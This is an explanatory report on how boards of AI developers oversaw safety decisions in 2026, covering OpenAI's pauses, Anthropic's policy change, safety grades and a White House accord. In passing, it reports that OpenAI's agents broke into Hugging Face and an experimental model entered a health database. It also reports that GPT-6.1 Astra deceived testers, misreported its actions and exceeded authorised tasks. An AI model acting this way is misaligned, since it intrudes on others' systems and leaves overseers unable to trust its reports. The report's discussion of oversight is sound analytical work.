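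The proposal failed, as did every other shareholder proposal at the meeting, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) AGM 2026 summary*. All 11 directors won re-election. Five investor groups had campaigned against four of them, including Gorelick, for keeping shareholder proposals off the ballot. The groups also complained that the directors had failed to engage properly with the proposals' sponsors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026). Another of the four, Andrew Ng, is an AI researcher, so the board would have lost some of its technical knowledge if the campaign had removed him.

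These defeats differ from those at Meta because no single shareholder caused them. Bezos has less than 10% of the votes, and investors who hold 25% of Amazon's shares can call a special meeting. If most shareholders had wanted an independent chair, they could have elected directors who would appoint one. Microsoft's shareholders could do the same. At Meta, shareholders other than Zuckerberg cannot force such a change even if they all agree.

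A majority of the directors at Microsoft or Amazon could refuse to release a model on safety grounds, overrule a chief executive who insisted on releasing it, and dismiss one who ignored them. They would have to justify the cost to investors, who might replace them for being too cautious. Meta's directors could vote the same way, but their decision would last only if Zuckerberg agreed.

### Nvidia's founder and its board

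In November 2026, Nvidia's directors had to decide whether to keep Jensen Huang, a founder who did not control the votes. Huang had run the chipmaker for 33 years and owned about 3.6% of it. The board had opened an inquiry, led by independent directors with help from outside lawyers, into whether a foreign intelligence operation had targeted him. At first, the board also expressed confidence in him.

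Nvidia's directors met on 11 November to consider removing Jensen Huang, according to an unnamed source in Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). The company announced his resignation the next day. The board put the finance chief, Colette Kress, temporarily in charge and named one of its directors, Harvey Jones, as the company's first chair.

Nvidia's board was better prepared than OpenAI's had been in 2023. It had outside lawyers and an interim leader who had been at the company for 13 years, and it used its announcement to promise customers and staff continuity. It was also handling a resignation, so it did not have to defend a dismissal. If the directors had dismissed Huang, his 3.6% stake would not have let him replace them, whereas Zuckerberg's stake in Meta would let him replace its directors.

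## What did boards do in the safety decisions of 2026?

OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026, then shelved a new model on safety grounds. Sam Altman and his head of safety explained the August pause and the shelving in public. Their statements leave open whether the board's Safety and Security Committee ordered these decisions, approved them or only heard about them. Anthropic weakened its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, a change that its rules required the board to approve.

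The best-documented cases do not show directors opposing a chief executive, so they are poor evidence of which side would prevail in a dispute. In September the leaders of six companies promised the White House that a board committee would oversee their safety controls, but nobody can enforce that promise.

### OpenAI's two pauses

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped models on its research computers from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and later restored some of that access case by case. Altman announced a broader pause on 18 August. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks, suspending the stage in which models learn by trial and error. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on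 hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company was responding to the attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources into safety work.

Altman wrote that "we" had paused the training because models were improving so quickly. "We" could mean Altman, his managers or the board. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Altman wanted the whole industry to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI acted without waiting for its competitors. Three weeks later Christiano joined the Safety and Security Committee and wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders took the risks. He did not say whether the committee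 had taken part in the pause.

Staff make many of the smaller decisions to stop. OpenAI's expanded monitoring system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. A committee of part-time directors could not work at that speed, but it could check afterwards whether the teams had followed the rule and whether a manager had pressed them to carry on. It could also protect the system's budget, since monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

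To do any of this, the directors need reliable information from staff. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, and that they all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Even on OpenAI's account, one manager oversees the assessment of all these risks, which makes it more important that the committee can question the specialists directly.

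In late September OpenAI again halted training of some of its most advanced models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. By then the company had disclosed several more incidents in which models behaved in ways it had not intended. In one, an experimental model got into an Australian health system's database.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

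On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

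The Safety and Security Committee could have made this decision itself. Jain explained the decision publicly, and in her published comments she described the standard the model had missed but did not say who had applied it. The committee may have refused its approval, or managers may have withdrawn the model before the committee had to decide.

A safety committee shows its independence only when it stops something that managers want. If Altman and Jain had already decided against the release, the committee's agreement would be little evidence of its power. The two delays that Zico Kolter described in court are also little evidence of it, since by his account nobody resisted them.

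Shelving the model a day before OpenAI's annual developers' conference was embarrassing, but other products limited the damage. The company had added two models to its GPT-6 range the week before and said that more would follow soon. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, called OpenAI's decision to take more time a good one. But she doubted that the public could trust any of the leading developers to weigh the risks properly with a competitor close behind.

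Altman kept his job after the attack, both pauses and the decision to shelve the model. The directors may have privately criticised managers or cut their pay. They may also have concluded that the company's leaders responded well. That would be a reasonable view of the pauses, but it would not explain how the July attack could happen.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed it to pause if those safeguards were not ready, whatever its competitors did. In version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic promised only to consider a pause, and whether it would do so depended partly on its competitors.

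The previous version of Anthropic's safety policy required the board to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed that rule, its directors approved the weaker version and its trustees had a chance to object. The rule does not show how long the directors debated the change or whether any voted against it.

The trust's appointees did not become a majority of Anthropic's board until April, after the change, so it doesn't show how the current board would have decided. The new majority could have proposed going back to the old promise, but had not done so by 3 June, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, stopped collecting evidence for its latest ratings of AI companies. One reviewer in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks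 across the industry. But directors could have supported the change in good faith, because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor and would then have less influence over what happens next.

Anthropic paused some training that summer, despite the weaker promise. On the day the company's shares began trading in November, Dario Amodei said that it would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to the Hindustan Times. He did not mention the board or say who would decide when a system was safe enough. An independent director who wanted to hold him to this pledge could not rely on the company's written policy, which requires less.

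OpenAI's behaviour also diverged from its written commitments. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Meta as companies that had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause even if others did not. Within three months of that evidence's cut-off date, OpenAI paused on its own. A weaker policy gives directors less to enforce, but a company can still be cautious when an incident frightens its leaders.

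### Who could stop a release at Meta, Google and xAI?

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. It is unclear whether the independent directors could have ordered the delay, because the Institute's reviewers found that Meta's safety framework gave the board no power over releases. Meta is also drafting a procedure for staff to report serious AI risks. It told the Institute in a survey that reports would end up with an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, none of which is a board committee.

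Google dealt with intrusions during tests of its Gemini models. Alphabet's independent chair could put such an incident on the board's agenda, but the Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. It recommended a clear decision-maker, an executive responsible for risk and an independent audit.

People used xAI's Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including minors, and in January 2026 the company restricted its image tools. SpaceX did not buy xAI until February, so its directors were not yet responsible for Grok. The Institute's reviewers later found that xAI's framework named no decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, and had no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about release. A company can restrict a tool without such a procedure once the harm is public,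 but it probably needs one to stop a dangerous model before release.

OpenAI's arrangements have a different weakness. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews risks, but executives can override the group's advice. The Safety and Security Committee can still halt the release, but only if it hears about the disagreement. OpenAI also told the Institute that outside testers finished their work only after employees had used the model widely for a time. A committee that concentrates on public releases could therefore review a model's risks weeks after employees had started using it.

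### How the safety grades compare with board structure

The Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies. The table shows each company's grade for governance and accountability, and how the company or its parent fills the roles of chair and chief executive. The experts did not grade Microsoft or Amazon.

| Developer | Governance grade | Chair and chief executive | What reviewers found about safety decisions |
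|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | Separate, but brother and sister | A named officer is responsible for the policy, and outsiders review risk reports |
| OpenAI | C | Separate | Executives can override the internal advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | C- | Separate at Alphabet | Unclear who can halt a release without executives |
| Meta | D+ | Combined | The framework gives the board no power over releases |
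| xAI | F | Combined at SpaceX | No defined decision-maker or oversight body |

The three developers with separate roles have the three best grades, and the two with a single controlling founder have the worst. Part of this pattern is circular, because one of the four indicators behind the grade is the company's structure and mandate, so it supports separation and limits on founders less than it appears to. A company with a trust or a nonprofit in charge can earn a better grade for having that structure, whether or not the structure has ever changed a decision.

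The other three indicators concern whistleblowing, which matters to boards mainly as a source of information. The leading companies have almost the same scores for the quality of their whistleblowing policies, with Anthropic at 5.7 out of 10, Google at 5.6 and OpenAI at 5.4. So the gap between a B and a C- must come from the other indicators or from the weight each reviewer gave them.

Readers who look only at the overall grade can also miss the detail that matters most to a board. The Institute checked whether staff could report a senior executive through a separate channel, such as a direct line to the board's audit committee. OpenAI and Google got full marks for this, while Anthropic and Meta got none. An Anthropic employee with a complaint about Dario Amodei might therefore have more trouble reaching the independent directors than readers would expect from the company's overall grade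 of B.

xAI's F partly reflects how little it disclosed. It did not answer the latest survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and the Institute gives no points for a safeguard it has no information about. This is a defensible way to grade transparency, but it cannot distinguish a missing safeguard from one the company has kept private. Even where companies answered, the Institute could not verify what they said. Its evidence also stops before the July attack, so the grades reflect neither the incident nor OpenAI's response.

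### Why the pattern cannot show that structure changed behaviour

With so few companies, chance alone could produce the pattern. There are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so even if the grades had nothing to do with combined roles, the two companies with combined roles would have a one in ten chance of coming last. Also comparing founders' votes, the share of independent directors and the number of committees raises the odds of finding some pattern by coincidence.

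Any real relationship could also run in the other direction. Anthropic's founders created the trust because they were already worried about AI's dangers, and they might have run a cautious company without it. Musk gave himself almost complete control of SpaceX, and a founder who wants that much freedom may also want fewer safety procedures. Research on ordinary companies has the same selection problem, but it can draw on hundreds or thousands of boards.

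The companies are also not independent of one another. Toner described them as locked in a race to build a technology they see as inevitable. They hire from the same pool of researchers and react to one another's incidents, and in September both Altman and Amodei called for the industry to slow down. That year, a company controlled by a nonprofit, one with a trust and one with a controlling founder all held something back on safety grounds. Shared pressure could explain why they acted, though their structures may have affected how quickly they did so or how much they gave up.

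Most of the facts also come from the companies themselves. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past behaviour in tests and has warned that it may find more incidents. A company that looks harder for problems and publishes what it finds will appear less safe than one that does neither, so counting disclosed incidents could make a well-informed board look worse than a poorly informed one.

### What the White House accord asks of boards

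On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop their own models, did not sign.

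Each company promised four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the process, receives the auditors' reports and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

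The second layer resembles the internal audit team that Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, as long as it reports directly to the committee. The committee might need to delay a model to ensure that a company fixes a problem, but the accord does not specify whether it can order a delay when the chief executive objects.

The accord would probably require the most change at SpaceX, which went public without a separate safety committee. OpenAI and Anthropic already have one, and Meta could give the job to its audit and privacy committee. Zuckerberg and Musk can ensure that their boards set up the committee, but can also replace its members. Brockman, who is not a director of OpenAI, had less power to carry out what he signed.

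### Why nobody can enforce it, and what has happened since

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". It has no government-appointed auditor or standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own evaluator and largely decide what the evaluator examines. The Institute had already warned that payments from developers limited the independence of some outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

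A listed company that falsely told investors it had hired an auditor could be sued for misleading them. But that lawsuit would depend on the false statement, and a company that openly ignored the accord would not have made one. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering doing so.

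State laws are narrower but have legal force. The Institute points to the independent audits required under Illinois's SB 315. California's SB 53 requires large developers to let staff report catastrophic risks anonymously. They must share those reports with their directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any director whom a report accuses.

On 3 December officials met representatives of all six companies to set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the White House's account of what they agreed.

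| Step | Deadline | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" to it |
| Announce a process for setting up internal controls | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" to it |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" to it |
| Hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim" to do it |

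The board's part has the weakest wording and shares the latest deadline. This order makes practical sense because a committee can review very little before the company has hired auditors and set its standards. But the auditors would start work before the committee had met, so managers would probably choose them and decide what they examine. To form its own view of the company's safety, the committee could use its first meeting to ask the auditors, without managers in the room, what they had not been allowed to see.
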